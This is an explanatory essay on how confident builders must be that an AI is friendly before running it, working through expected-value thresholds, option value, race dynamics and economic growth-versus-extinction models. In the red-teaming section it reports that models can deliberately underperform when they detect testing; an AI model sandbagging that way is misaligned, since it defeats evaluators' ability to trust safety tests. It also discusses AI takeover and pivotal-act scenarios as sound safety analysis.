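# How confident must we be that an AI is friendly before running it?

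## The decision and the simplest way to calculate it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or bad aims of its own. Part of the field concerns what builders should do with an AI that could change the world a great deal when they think its aims are probably good but are not sure. Older texts call an AI *friendly*, and newer ones call it *aligned*, if its aims are good enough that running it leads to a good outcome. The builders can run the AI, letting it act in the world with effects that may be irreversible. They can wait, keeping it switched off while they test it or design a safer one. Or they can abandon it.

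Nobody can be certain that a machine as complicated as an AI is friendly, so its builders need to know how much doubt is acceptable, which depends on the situation. Ninety percent confidence would be reckless if a much safer design were due next year, but it might be plenty if a war or a plague were about to kill most people and the AI could stop it.

### Expected value and the required probability

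The usual starting point is expected value, which we calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A bet that pays 100 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 70. The simplest decision rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value.

The calculation uses four quantities. The builders' *credence*, p, is the probability they should assign to the AI being friendly, after allowing for their own possible errors. G is the value of running a friendly AI, and B is the value of running an unfriendly one. W, the *baseline*, is the value of everything the builders expect to happen if they don't run the AI now, including any chance to run a safer one later.

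Running the AI has an expected value of pG + (1 − p)B. That beats the baseline when

pG + (1 − p)B > W,

and solving for p gives the lowest credence at which running is the better choice:

**p\* = (W − B) / (G − B).**

This is the *required probability*, p\*, which measures how far the baseline W lies along the scale from B to G. Adding the same amount to all three values or doubling them doesn't change p\*, so the units are arbitrary. As W rises from B to G, p\* rises from zero, where the builders have nothing to lose, to one, where no amount of confidence justifies the risk.

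Doctors have had this formula for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Pauker and Kassirer devised for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is how much treatment helps a sick patient and the harm is how much it hurts a healthy one. Substituting G − W for the benefit and W − B for the harm gives p\*.

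Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting bad outcomes twice. If the definition of the disease already includes the bad outcomes that treatment should prevent, those outcomes enter the formula through both the probability and the values. The same mistake can be made with AI. A friendly AI is by definition one that turns out well, so the chance that an AI will turn out badly belongs in p, and anyone who also lowers G for that chance counts it twice.

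### Four cases

The table uses a scale on which G is 100 and human extinction is 0. It gives p\* for a good baseline and a poor one, first for an unfriendly AI that would cause extinction and then for one that would cause something far worse.

| Baseline (W) | Unfriendly AI (B) | Required probability (p\*) | Risk of an unfriendly AI that p\* permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
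| 20 | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 90 | −900 | 99% | 1% |
| 20 | −900 | 92% | 8% |

A baseline of 90 describes people who expect to do nearly as well without this particular AI, perhaps because a safer one is on its way. They have only 10 points to gain by running it and 90 to lose. A baseline of 20 describes people who expect to miss out on 80 of the 100 possible points if they leave the AI off. Under the formula, they can run an AI that is four times as likely to be unfriendly as friendly, because a one-in-five chance of the full 100 is worth the same as the 20 points they expect without it.

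The −900 stands for an outcome worse than extinction, such as a future in which an AI keeps vast numbers of people alive and suffering. The scale from B to G is now 1,000 points long, and both baselines are near the top. Having the poor baseline instead of the good one, a difference of 70 points, now lowers the required probability by only 7 percentage points, compared with 70 when B was 0. A bad enough failure therefore nearly cancels the effect of a poor baseline.

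The last column shows, though, that the poor baseline permits eight times as much risk as the good one, whatever the value of B. A builder who could measure risk to the nearest percent would therefore care a lot about the baseline. But it's doubtful that anyone can tell a 92% chance of good aims from a 99% chance, so for practical purposes both mean being very sure.

B is also an average over all the ways an unfriendly AI could behave. Someone who thinks one unfriendly AI in ten would bring about the −900 outcome, and the rest would cause extinction, should set B at −90. The required probability is then about 95% for the good baseline and 58% for the poor one. This probability depends heavily on a guess about how many failures would be worse than extinction, and there is little evidence to guide it.

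### What belongs in the baseline

W should be the value of waiting or of abandoning the AI, whichever is better. It is the easiest of the three values to get wrong, because it is tempting to consider only abandonment and compare running the AI with a world that never has one.

Waiting can be worth a surprising amount when the alternative is irreversible. Economists worked this out for the environment in the 1970s, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest. A landowner can clear the forest for farming or keep it. The farm's income is predictable, but the forest might hold something very valuable, and more research will settle whether it does. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits for the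 research therefore gets 320 if the forest proves valuable and 140 if it does not. At even odds, waiting is worth 230, compared with 190 for committing today to keep the forest. The extra 40 comes entirely from learning before choosing. Clearing the forest today gives up the chance to learn first, so it is the better choice only if it is worth more than 230.

The same reasoning can greatly change the required probability for an AI. Suppose B = 0 and abandoning AI altogether leaves a world worth 20. If running and abandoning are the only options, p\* is 20%. Now suppose the builders have a test that takes a few years and reveals for certain whether the AI is friendly. The delay loses 5 points, so a friendly AI that starts late is worth 95. Waiting has an expected value of 95p + 20(1 − p), and running at once has an expected value of 100p. These are equal at p = 80%, so the test raises the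 required probability from 20% to 80%, although the AI and the stakes have not changed. With B at −900, the test raises it from 92% to about 99.5%.

(The formula for p\* still holds here. At a credence of 80%, waiting is worth 80, and W = 80 gives p\* = 80%. The complication is that W now rises with p, because builders who are hopeful about the AI are also hopeful about running it later.)

How much the builders can learn matters more than how long they wait. If the test catches only half of unfriendly AIs, the required confidence with B = 0 falls from 80% to 67%. If it catches none, the delay brings only losses and the requirement drops back to 20%. The OECD chapter makes the same point about forests, where there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

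*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) builds this kind of learning into an economic model of AI. In the model, a planner decides which sectors of an economy should switch to a new technology. The technology grows faster than the old one, but it may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the risk. The planner maximises expected value and has no special dislike of risk, yet still adopts the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do least damage.

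They also find that, after an initial period, faster growth in the new technology calls for *slower* adoption. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. The other is that a short delay loses very little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. A large G is thus a weaker argument for haste than it seems, because W usually includes much of G too.

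Their planner learns just by letting time pass, which is a disputable assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover an AI's harms only by using it, so they learn nothing by waiting. Suppose using the AI yields a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful AI also does damage of 2 per period, and the second of two periods counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, the planner needs a 50% probability that the AI is harmless. If the planner can withdraw the AI after seeing harm, the required probability under Gans's payoffs falls to about 34%, because the first period also serves as a test. (Gans prints this threshold with a sign reversed, so the figure here is derived from the expected payoff in the same proof.) If the planner cannot withdraw it, full adoption requires about 66%.

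Gans has in mind harms like misinformation and lost jobs, which a society can survive and respond to, and the argument seems right for those. It doesn't help with an AI whose failure would leave nobody able to use the lesson. It does suggest that builders should look for small, reversible trials, if the AI's behaviour in a trial is a fair guide to its behaviour in wide use. Firms buying AI have a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment and waiting with a limited pilot, which lets a firm pay a little for information.

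*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats the business literature's caution that a delay counts as a real option only if the right to act later is credible, the downside is bounded and there is a meaningful decision left to make. Each of these conditions can fail for AI builders. A less careful team may run its own system first. Danger may also build up for as long as the world stays as it is (*state risk*, unlike the one-off *transition risk* of running the AI). Either possibility lowers W, so an estimate of W has to include both.

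### Two ways to be wrong

Builders who judge whether an AI is friendly can make two mistakes. They can reject a friendly AI (a *false negative*) or accept an unfriendly one (a *false positive*). Many people in AI safety think a false positive is so much worse that builders should tolerate a great many false negatives to avoid it.

Worley (2019) gives the simplest version of the argument in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*. Worley expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, to lead to either total success or existential catastrophe, with little in between. Rejecting an alignment method that would have worked (a false negative) delays a good AI, which Worley counts as a comparatively small loss, whereas accepting a method that fails leads to catastrophe. Researchers should therefore prefer false negatives, "all else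 equal".

Worley gives advice on which research to pursue rather than when to run an AI. Researchers cannot easily lower their overall rate of error, but they can choose assumptions that do less damage if false. For instance, Worley recommends against designing an AI on the assumption that there are moral facts for it to discover. If there are none, the AI might mistake some principle for a moral fact and override what people want.

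The values that determine p\* also determine which mistake is worse. Rejecting a friendly AI loses G − W, and accepting an unfriendly one loses W − B. If G is 100, the baseline W is 90 and extinction B is 0, those losses are 10 and 90, so Worley is right that a false positive is worse, in this case by a factor of nine. If W is 20 instead, the losses are 80 and 20, and a false negative is worse. In general, a false positive is the worse mistake only if W is above the midpoint between B and G.

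The argument therefore assumes that a good AI will still be available later and that not much will go wrong in the meantime. That is often reasonable, but it fails when waiting is itself deadly or when a delay is likely to mean never getting a good AI. The argument is safer when failure could be worse than extinction. With B at −900, the midpoint is −400, and a false positive remains the worse mistake even if waiting leads to certain extinction.

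Worley describes one case where all else is not equal. Some proposed alignment methods work only on an AI's algorithms and behaviour. Others would engage with its mind, and would fail if it had none. Avoiding false positives seems to favour the first kind, but Worley thinks those methods will almost never succeed because of *Goodhart's curse*, in which an optimiser that pushes hard on a measure of good values tends to make the measure diverge from the values. Worley concludes that researchers should accept the riskier assumption that the AI will be conscious, and design for that.

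I'm wary of relying much on the example itself, because it's a big step from "the measure drifts" to "the method reliably fails."

Worley first rates the methods that don't require the AI to have a mind as low in false positives, because they would work whether or not it had one. If the drift is real, that rating was too generous, because an AI that scores well on every measure of alignment while its real aims diverge is a false positive. Even with these doubts, the general lesson still holds that caution has no value if the cautious path cannot lead to a friendly AI.

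### The height of the bar and the evidence for clearing it

The value of p\* depends on the stakes and the baseline, so the builders could calculate it without examining the AI. Whether their confidence in the AI is justified is a separate question. An evaluation or a safety argument gives a *stated confidence*, but the builders' credence may need to be lower because the evaluation itself may contain errors.

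Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. Kaur's rule for releasing a model uses a ratio, L, which is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from a needless delay. (Kaur calls an unsafe release a false negative because the test missed something, while Worley calls it a false positive.) The developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. This threshold is equivalent to p\*, with L = (W − B) / (G − W). If L is 100, the required probability that the model is safe is about 99%, close to the table's case of a good baseline and a failure worse than extinction.

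Suppose a regulator adopts that ratio and starts with even odds. The tests must then shift the odds a hundredfold towards safety. Kaur calculates how many prompts in a row the model would have to answer harmlessly, assuming that a safe model misbehaves half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model misbehaves once in 100 prompts, 915 harmless answers are enough. If it misbehaves once in 1,000, the number rises to 9,204, and if once in 10,000, to 92,097. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. The required confidence is 99% in all three cases, but a test of that size could show that a model meets it only for the most common kind of harm.

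Even these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent and resemble real use, and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect that they are being tested. An AI with bad aims and enough power might achieve those aims by misbehaving only once.

Disputes about running an AI often confuse how confident we must be with how confident we are. One person may object because the baseline is good and there is no hurry, and another because the safety tests are poor. More testing could satisfy the second person without changing the first person's mind. The two can also differ within a single decision. If a team reports 97% confidence that its AI is friendly, and the baseline is poor and failure could be worse than extinction, the required confidence p\* might be 92%. The team should then run the AI if its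 reported confidence is accurate. But if such reports have been right only nine times in ten, its credence should be nearer 90%, and it should not run the AI.

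## Running a doubtful AI when the alternative looks worse

If the baseline is bad enough, the formula for p\* permits running an AI that will probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of one of the first institutes to study AI safety, argued with his readers about this in September 2008. Nobody was close to having such an AI then, but people still take much the same positions today.

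### The 2008 exchange

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes realising in 2002 that the AI he had wanted to build in the late 1990s would have destroyed the world, if it had worked at all. He had made careful arguments for pressing on, including reasons to tolerate some risk of a basic mistake. He came to think those arguments had convinced him only because he didn't understand the problem well enough to see what would go wrong. In his view, only one policy could have saved him in that state of ignorance: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

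Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that somebody else would probably finish first, because Yudkowsky's group was small and was attempting a harder version of the problem than its competitors while allowing itself fewer methods. Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to thought that worrying about safety was nuts. He preferred a machine that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly will. He therefore wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since a provably safe design would be no use if an earlier AI had already killed everyone.

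Vladimir Nesov replied to Legg with some numbers. If you know that your plan has a chance of success of, say, 1%, then you already have a design for a friendly AI, though maybe not a very good one. You should run it if doom is otherwise 99.9% likely. (Several readers took this comment for Yudkowsky's own. It appears under Nesov's name, and Yudkowsky answered it with approval, joking that somebody was channelling him.)

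But Nesov doubted that anyone would ever know of such a 1% chance. He compared the problem to finding a 150-bit key, a string of 150 ones and zeros that is useless unless every digit is right. Someone who has 100 digits and finds ten more at the last minute improves the odds of guessing the rest about a thousandfold, but only from one in a quadrillion to one in a trillion. Last-minute safety measures might likewise improve an AI's chances greatly and still leave them negligible. A builder who understood the problem well enough to be sure of a 1% chance would probably soon be 99% sure of success, minus some allowance for unexpected problems.

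### Testing the three positions

Nesov's rule works well on a scale where a good outcome G is 100 and extinction is 0. If doom is 99.9% likely without the AI, the baseline W is 0.1 and the required probability of friendliness is 0.1%. An AI with a 1% chance of being friendly has ten times the required probability.

Even a small chance that the AI does something worse than the doom it is supposed to prevent can eliminate the margin. Suppose the doom is an asteroid, which would simply kill everyone, and that one unfriendly AI in a thousand would bring about the −900 outcome of mass suffering. The average value of failure, B, is then −0.9, and p\* rises to about 1%.

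Legg's case is different because the doom comes from another AI, which could fail in all the same ways. Call the probability that the rival's AI is friendly r. If the rival is certain to launch unless we do, the baseline is W = rG + (1 − r)B. Putting that into the formula gives

p\* = (W − B) / (G − B) = r.

The team should run its AI if it is more likely to be friendly than the rival's, however bad failure would be. This is Legg's position.

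But the rival has to be *certain* to launch. Suppose instead that there is a probability m that the rival launches while the team waits, and that otherwise the team finishes a better AI, with a probability s of being friendly. Then

p\* = mr + (1 − m)s.

If the rival's AI has a 5% chance of being friendly and the team's improved AI would have a 90% chance, the team's current AI needs at least a 5% chance to be worth running when the rival is certain to finish first. That minimum rises to 47.5% when the odds are even, and to 81.5% when the rival has only a one-in-ten chance of finishing first. A commenter called Yvain similarly argued that a careful team should keep working on safety as long as it is still confident of beating its competitors.

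Taken literally, Yudkowsky's policy sets p\* at 100%, which would be right only if waiting were as good as already having a friendly AI. His approval of Nesov's comment suggests a better reading, that he was talking about how much credence to give an AI's friendliness. If you can't tell whether the ground is safe because you don't understand landmines, your feeling that it's probably safe is no evidence that it is, and your credence should be very low. That is compatible with running, in an emergency, an AI that has a 1% chance of being friendly, provided somebody really knows that the chance is 1%.

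He also thought that m was small. He expected that anyone careless enough to charge ahead would waste years on sloppy approaches, and that anyone clever enough to succeed would eventually notice the danger and stop. A later commenter, William_Quixote, objected that clever people may just be willing to take more risks with other people's lives, and that decent ones may work for institutions that push them into it. The objection has held up better than the original claim. By 2022 Yudkowsky himself expected that, two years after one group could destroy the world with AI, five more would be able to.

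Legg and Nesov's remaining disagreement is about whether partial safety work helps. If a year of hurried work raises the chance of a friendly AI from 5% to 20%, Legg is right to want that work included in whichever AI comes first. If the problem is like the 150-bit key, the hurried work achieves almost nothing, and the only hope is to find time to finish it. They couldn't settle this in 2008, and the whole argument still depends on which answer one assumes.

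### Half a chance of killing a billion people

Yudkowsky's expectation about the five other groups comes from *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons why AI is likely to kill everyone. He also writes there that if somebody could build a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, "I'll take it." The AI would have to be able to perform a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop everybody else from building an unfriendly one.

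Four months later, Nate Soares, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, turned this into a definition. His post *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022) calls an AI safe, even without certainty or proof, if running it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

This would be a horrifying standard for a launch, and one reader asked whether Soares would really be content to release such an AI. But both men offer the number mainly to show how far off safety is. Yudkowsky thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to anything less than certain death. He thinks a team that had reached a 50% risk could bring it below 5% "with only slightly more effort".

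Soares compares this to a computer circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which is nearly as good as a perfect one because you can run it repeatedly and take a majority vote. About 13,500 independent runs would cut the error rate to 1%. The comparison is weak because nobody can launch an AI 13,500 times and take a vote. The better argument is Nesov's old one, that a team able to get to 50% must already understand most of the problem. That's plausible, but it was a guess about an AI nobody had built.

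If the guess is right, 50% is too low a bar for a team with time, because a team at 50% could wait a little and reach 95%. If a rival's AI would certainly be fatal, and m is again the chance that a rival launches during the wait, then waiting is worth 95(1 − m) points and launching now is worth 50. Launching now is therefore better only if m is above about 47%. But 50% is too high a bar for a team that has no prospect of improving its AI and expects everyone to die if it doesn't launch. That team should accept much worse odds. A 50% bar does make sense for a team that expects about an even chance of disaster within months, and *AGI Ruin* repeatedly describes a rival who destroys the world six months later.

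The requirement of a pivotal act matters as much as the percentage. *AGI Ruin* points out that a sponge is safe, but owning one doesn't prevent anybody else from destroying the world. In the formula, a harmless AI that leaves all the other dangers in place has a G barely above W. If W is 20 and G is 25, the required probability that the AI is friendly is 80%, for a gain of at most 5.

A reader of Soares's post rejected the plan behind the 50% bar, which is to use an AI to force everyone else to stop. The reader argued that this is a bad use for an AI and that safety should be a continuing process with several layers, such as monitoring and careful deployment. That process would be a much better alternative to running a doubtful AI than the one Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind. Someone who believes in it should therefore want far more than 50% confidence that the AI is friendly.

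### State risk and transition risk

Wars and engineered plagues, like rivals, can make waiting dangerous. They threaten humanity for as long as it stays vulnerable to them, and a friendly AI might end that vulnerability. Each year of waiting therefore adds some of this state risk, but it also gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, which comes from launching the AI.

In 2021 Binder published a simple model of when to stop waiting and run an AI. In the model, a friendly AI secures a good future and an unfriendly one causes extinction. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good future, so the model leaves out how well people live in the meantime, which Bostrom's timing model includes.

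Let P(t) be the probability that an AI launched at time t is friendly, and S(t) the probability that humanity survives until then. The chance of a good future is P(t)·S(t). Waiting raises P and lowers S. With a constant state risk d, survival falls at the rate dS, so the product changes at the rate

P′S − dPS = S(P′ − dP).

People should wait as long as P′/P, the yearly improvement in P as a proportion of P, is greater than d, the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

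Now suppose the transition risk, q = 1 − P, falls at a steady rate a. The yearly improvement in P is then aq. Setting aq equal to d(1 − q) and solving gives the transition risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

**q = d / (a + d).**

If safety research cuts the transition risk by 10% a year and state risk is 0.1% a year, people should launch once q has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. With a state risk of 1% a year, they should launch at 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. The table also includes a much more dangerous world. Its last two columns show how long people should wait if their AI now has a 50% chance of being friendly, and the chance of a good future that results.

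| State risk per year (d) | Transition risk at launch (q) | Required probability | Wait, starting from 50% | Chance of a good future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% | 17 years | 77% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | none | 50% |

Only the ratio of a to d affects the required probability, so safety research that is ten times slower has the same effect as a world that is ten times more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the 50% figure in the last row. Here it is the right launch standard only when outside danger grows as fast as safety research removes the danger of launching.

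The values of a are illustrations, and nobody knows how to measure the real value. If the 150-bit key is a good comparison, q stays near 100% for years and then drops, instead of falling steadily, and the people waiting can't tell how close the drop is.

Binder also leaves out failures worse than extinction. If G is 100, extinction is 0 and an unfriendly AI is −900, a launch is worth 100 − 1,000q. The same steps then reduce the permitted risk to a tenth of what it was, about 0.1% in the safer world and 0.9% in the more dangerous one.

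### Is any gamble eventually worth taking?

If the state risk stays constant at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving for a century, a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for ten thousand. The chance keeps shrinking towards zero. If only a friendly AI can end the danger, never launching one means certain extinction, and launching an AI with any chance of being friendly is eventually a better bet.

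This argument applies only to people who have run out of ways to improve their AI. While safety research is still making good progress, waiting is better, no matter how bad the long-run outlook is.

The argument for running a doubtful AI also depends on the danger staying constant. Suppose state risk starts at 0.1% a year but halves every 50 years, as people get better at preventing wars and plagues. Humanity then has about a 93% chance of surviving indefinitely without any AI. Even if that future were worth only 2 points out of 100, it would beat an AI with a 1% chance of being friendly. State risk may not fall this reliably, but it is hardly safer to assume that it will stay the same for ten thousand years.

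The argument also fails if an unfriendly AI could be worse than extinction. If that outcome is valued at −900, any launch with a transition risk above 10% has a negative expected value. People whose only available AI exceeds that risk would do better to accept eventual extinction than to run it.

### Selfish launchers and shared safety techniques

Binder also warns that people who have something to lose besides humanity's future may launch an AI sooner than everyone else would like. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may face a state risk of 1% a year when humanity as a whole faces 0.1%. It would then launch at a transition risk of 9%, while everyone else would prefer it to wait until that risk fell to 1%.

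Sharing a safety technique could therefore make the world more dangerous. If the technique brings q below 9% but not as low as 1%, the government may launch an AI that it otherwise wouldn't have launched.

For example, suppose a careful team has an AI with a 5% transition risk, a threatened government has one with a 50% risk, and each reduces its own risk by 10% a year. The careful team reaches its 1% target in about 16 years, ten months before the government reaches 9%. The total chance of disaster, including state risk in the meantime, is about 2.6%. If the careful team instead publishes its methods today, the government also gets an AI with a 5% risk and launches it at once, which nearly doubles the chance of disaster.

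The result depends on the careful team being ahead to begin with. If everyone already has the same techniques, the government will launch first anyway. A one-off improvement then only lets it launch earlier at the same transition risk or immediately at a lower risk, and either benefits humanity. So the model supports keeping a technique private only when the people who hold it are both more patient than their rivals and likely to finish before them, which many teams presumably believe about themselves.

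In a more detailed model, competitors respond to better safety research by speeding up, which cancels some of its benefit but not all. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines three AI companies racing to build systems that outperform the best human experts. Going faster improves a company's odds of winning the market, and the company takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, an illustrative figure borrowed from another group's scenario.

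If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies didn't speed up, the risk in this model would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by putting 61% of their computing power into making AI more capable, up from 50%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. On these figures, sharing safety research is still well worth doing.

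Hostility towards a rival lowers the baseline further. A race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), includes a number called *enmity* for how close to disaster a team considers a rival's victory. Suppose a rival's AI has an 80% chance of being friendly. A team that doesn't mind who wins should require 80% for its own AI. If the team values a rival's success only a quarter as much as its own, its baseline falls to 20%, and it will launch at that level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry about governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

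Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a huge catastrophe wouldn't frighten everyone into stopping. A catastrophe harms the team that waited just as much as the team that launched, so its size cancels out when a team compares launching with letting a rival launch. (B dropped out of Legg's case for the same reason.) Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals rationally launch even though the expected result, including the danger, is negative. A larger catastrophe widens that region, because the rivals launch at the same time as before but more of their launches have a negative expected result.

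Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the other side will continue regardless. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose work Tan discusses, consider the choice before a race begins. They find that both sides can have good reason to hold back if the harm from a misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The size of the catastrophe matters again in their analysis because one side's restraint can lead the other to hold back.

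### Who decides that things are desperate

The people who want to run an AI are often the ones who estimate how bad the alternative is. They may have spent years on the project, and a bleak view of the alternative can justify launching without further work on the AI. In 2008 Carl Shulman, another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, said that the argument that rivals are more reckless "is not wrong", and that the problem comes when people use it "in a biased fashion". Yudkowsky suspected that many researchers were frightened by the thought of a rival succeeding but didn't see their own fatal mistake as quite real.

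Mistakes about the baseline, W, can lead to large losses. With extinction at 0, each point of error in W moves the required probability by one percentage point. A team that believes the baseline is 20 will launch an AI with a 30% chance of being friendly. If the baseline is really 60, launching halves the expected value of the future, from 60 to 30.

A little experimental evidence suggests that competition affects people's choices more than the size of the danger does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned the player more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or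 90%, depending on the group.

Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

I wouldn't rely much on this. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned predictions had failed, and their players risked a private setback rather than a shared catastrophe. Taking more risks when you're behind may also be a good strategy in such a game. The study suggests that a rival's behaviour can lead people to take more risks even when the danger itself hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that players misjudged how desperate they were.

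A better way to check a claim of desperation is to ask why the situation is desperate. An approaching asteroid has no bearing on whether our AI is friendly. But if everyone is doomed because aligning an AI is extremely hard, it is extremely hard for us too. Someone who gives a rival's AI a 0.1% chance of being friendly and their own a 50% chance must be able to point to something they know that the rival doesn't. Otherwise, the pessimism that lowers p\* should also lower their credence that their own AI is friendly.

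The baseline also includes whatever the team could do about its rivals besides beating them. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows down sharply on its own, the other two cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three follow a common rule, the risk falls to 6%. In this model, a company is therefore wrong to say that its restraint would change nothing. If there is any real chance of a common rule, that company is also leaving a much better alternative out of W.

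Even if its estimate may be biased, a team cannot avoid estimating the baseline, because refusing to launch is also a bet on what will happen otherwise. If the emergency is real, everyone dies because the team waited. This is the best reply to Yudkowsky's original policy of ignoring time pressure until it is safe to proceed, which the possibility of bias might seem to favour. The team should instead correct its estimate for bias, and the correction can be quite simple. Suppose a team reports a baseline of 20%, but such reports have been right only half the time and the true figure has otherwise been 80%. The average is 50%, so the required probability should be 50% instead of 20%. That is much more demanding, but it still allows a desperate launch.

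It would help to have different people estimate the two probabilities. Yudkowsky told Legg that in theory you should be able to see both the problem and the ticking clock, but that in practice you won't. One group could therefore judge the AI without being told about the deadline. Another, with nothing to gain from a launch, could estimate the baseline and set the requirement before the test results come in. It would use evidence that outsiders can check, such as an asteroid's orbit, rather than rumours about a rival's progress. The groups would have to exist before the emergency, because a team that believes it has six months left is unlikely to take the time to set them up.

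## Jones's trade of economic growth against extinction risk

To avoid losing everything, a team facing an asteroid or a reckless rival might run an AI it isn't sure is friendly. People may also want to run one without such a threat, because it could make them far richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction that wealth would justify.

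Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. Each year it runs, the AI also has a fixed chance of killing everyone. A planner who wants the highest expected welfare for the whole population decides how long to run the AI before shutting it down for good.

### When to switch the AI off

Let g be the yearly growth rate while the AI runs, δ the yearly risk of extinction and T the number of years it runs. An average person's yearly consumption starts at c₀ and reaches c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant. The planner chooses T to maximise

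e^(−δT) · u(c),

where u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and death counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate multiply every option equally, so they don't affect the choice.

Running the AI a little longer raises utility at the rate g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It also loses utility at the rate δ·u(c), because everyone might die. The planner should stop when these are equal, which happens when

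**v(c\*) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)).**

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, and a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so the planner never starts. The planner runs the AI only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year.

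### Why a tenfold income may be worth little

How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*, and they often describe it with the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

The parameter γ sets the *curvature* of utility: the higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. γ also measures risk aversion, since people who gain little from extra wealth won't risk much to get it. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, called *logarithmic utility*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

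Suppose consumption today is 1 and ū is such that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Utility today is then 6 for every γ. The last column shows the largest one-off chance of extinction worth taking to raise income tenfold, if income would otherwise stay at today's level.

| Curvature (γ) | Utility today | Utility at 10 times the income | Utility at 100 times the income | Risk worth taking for 10 times the income |
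| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 10.61 | 28% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 6.99 | 13% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.49995 | 8% |

With γ = 2, utility from consumption can never exceed 7, and people already have 6, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a 14% risk of extinction. People who already live well need more years to enjoy their lives rather than more goods. As Jones remarks in his 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

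Philip Trammell doubts that the ceiling ū is fixed, as Tom Houlden reports in *'The AI Dilemma'* (TomHoulden, 2024). New medicines, foods and devices let a very rich person live better now than an equally rich person could a thousand years ago. If AI brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, ū should rise over time, and the planner should accept more risk.

### How much risk the planner accepts

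With logarithmic utility and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is 33%. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, accepting a total risk of 4% for a 57% rise in consumption. With γ = 3, the planner stops in under two and a half years, and the total risk is 2%.

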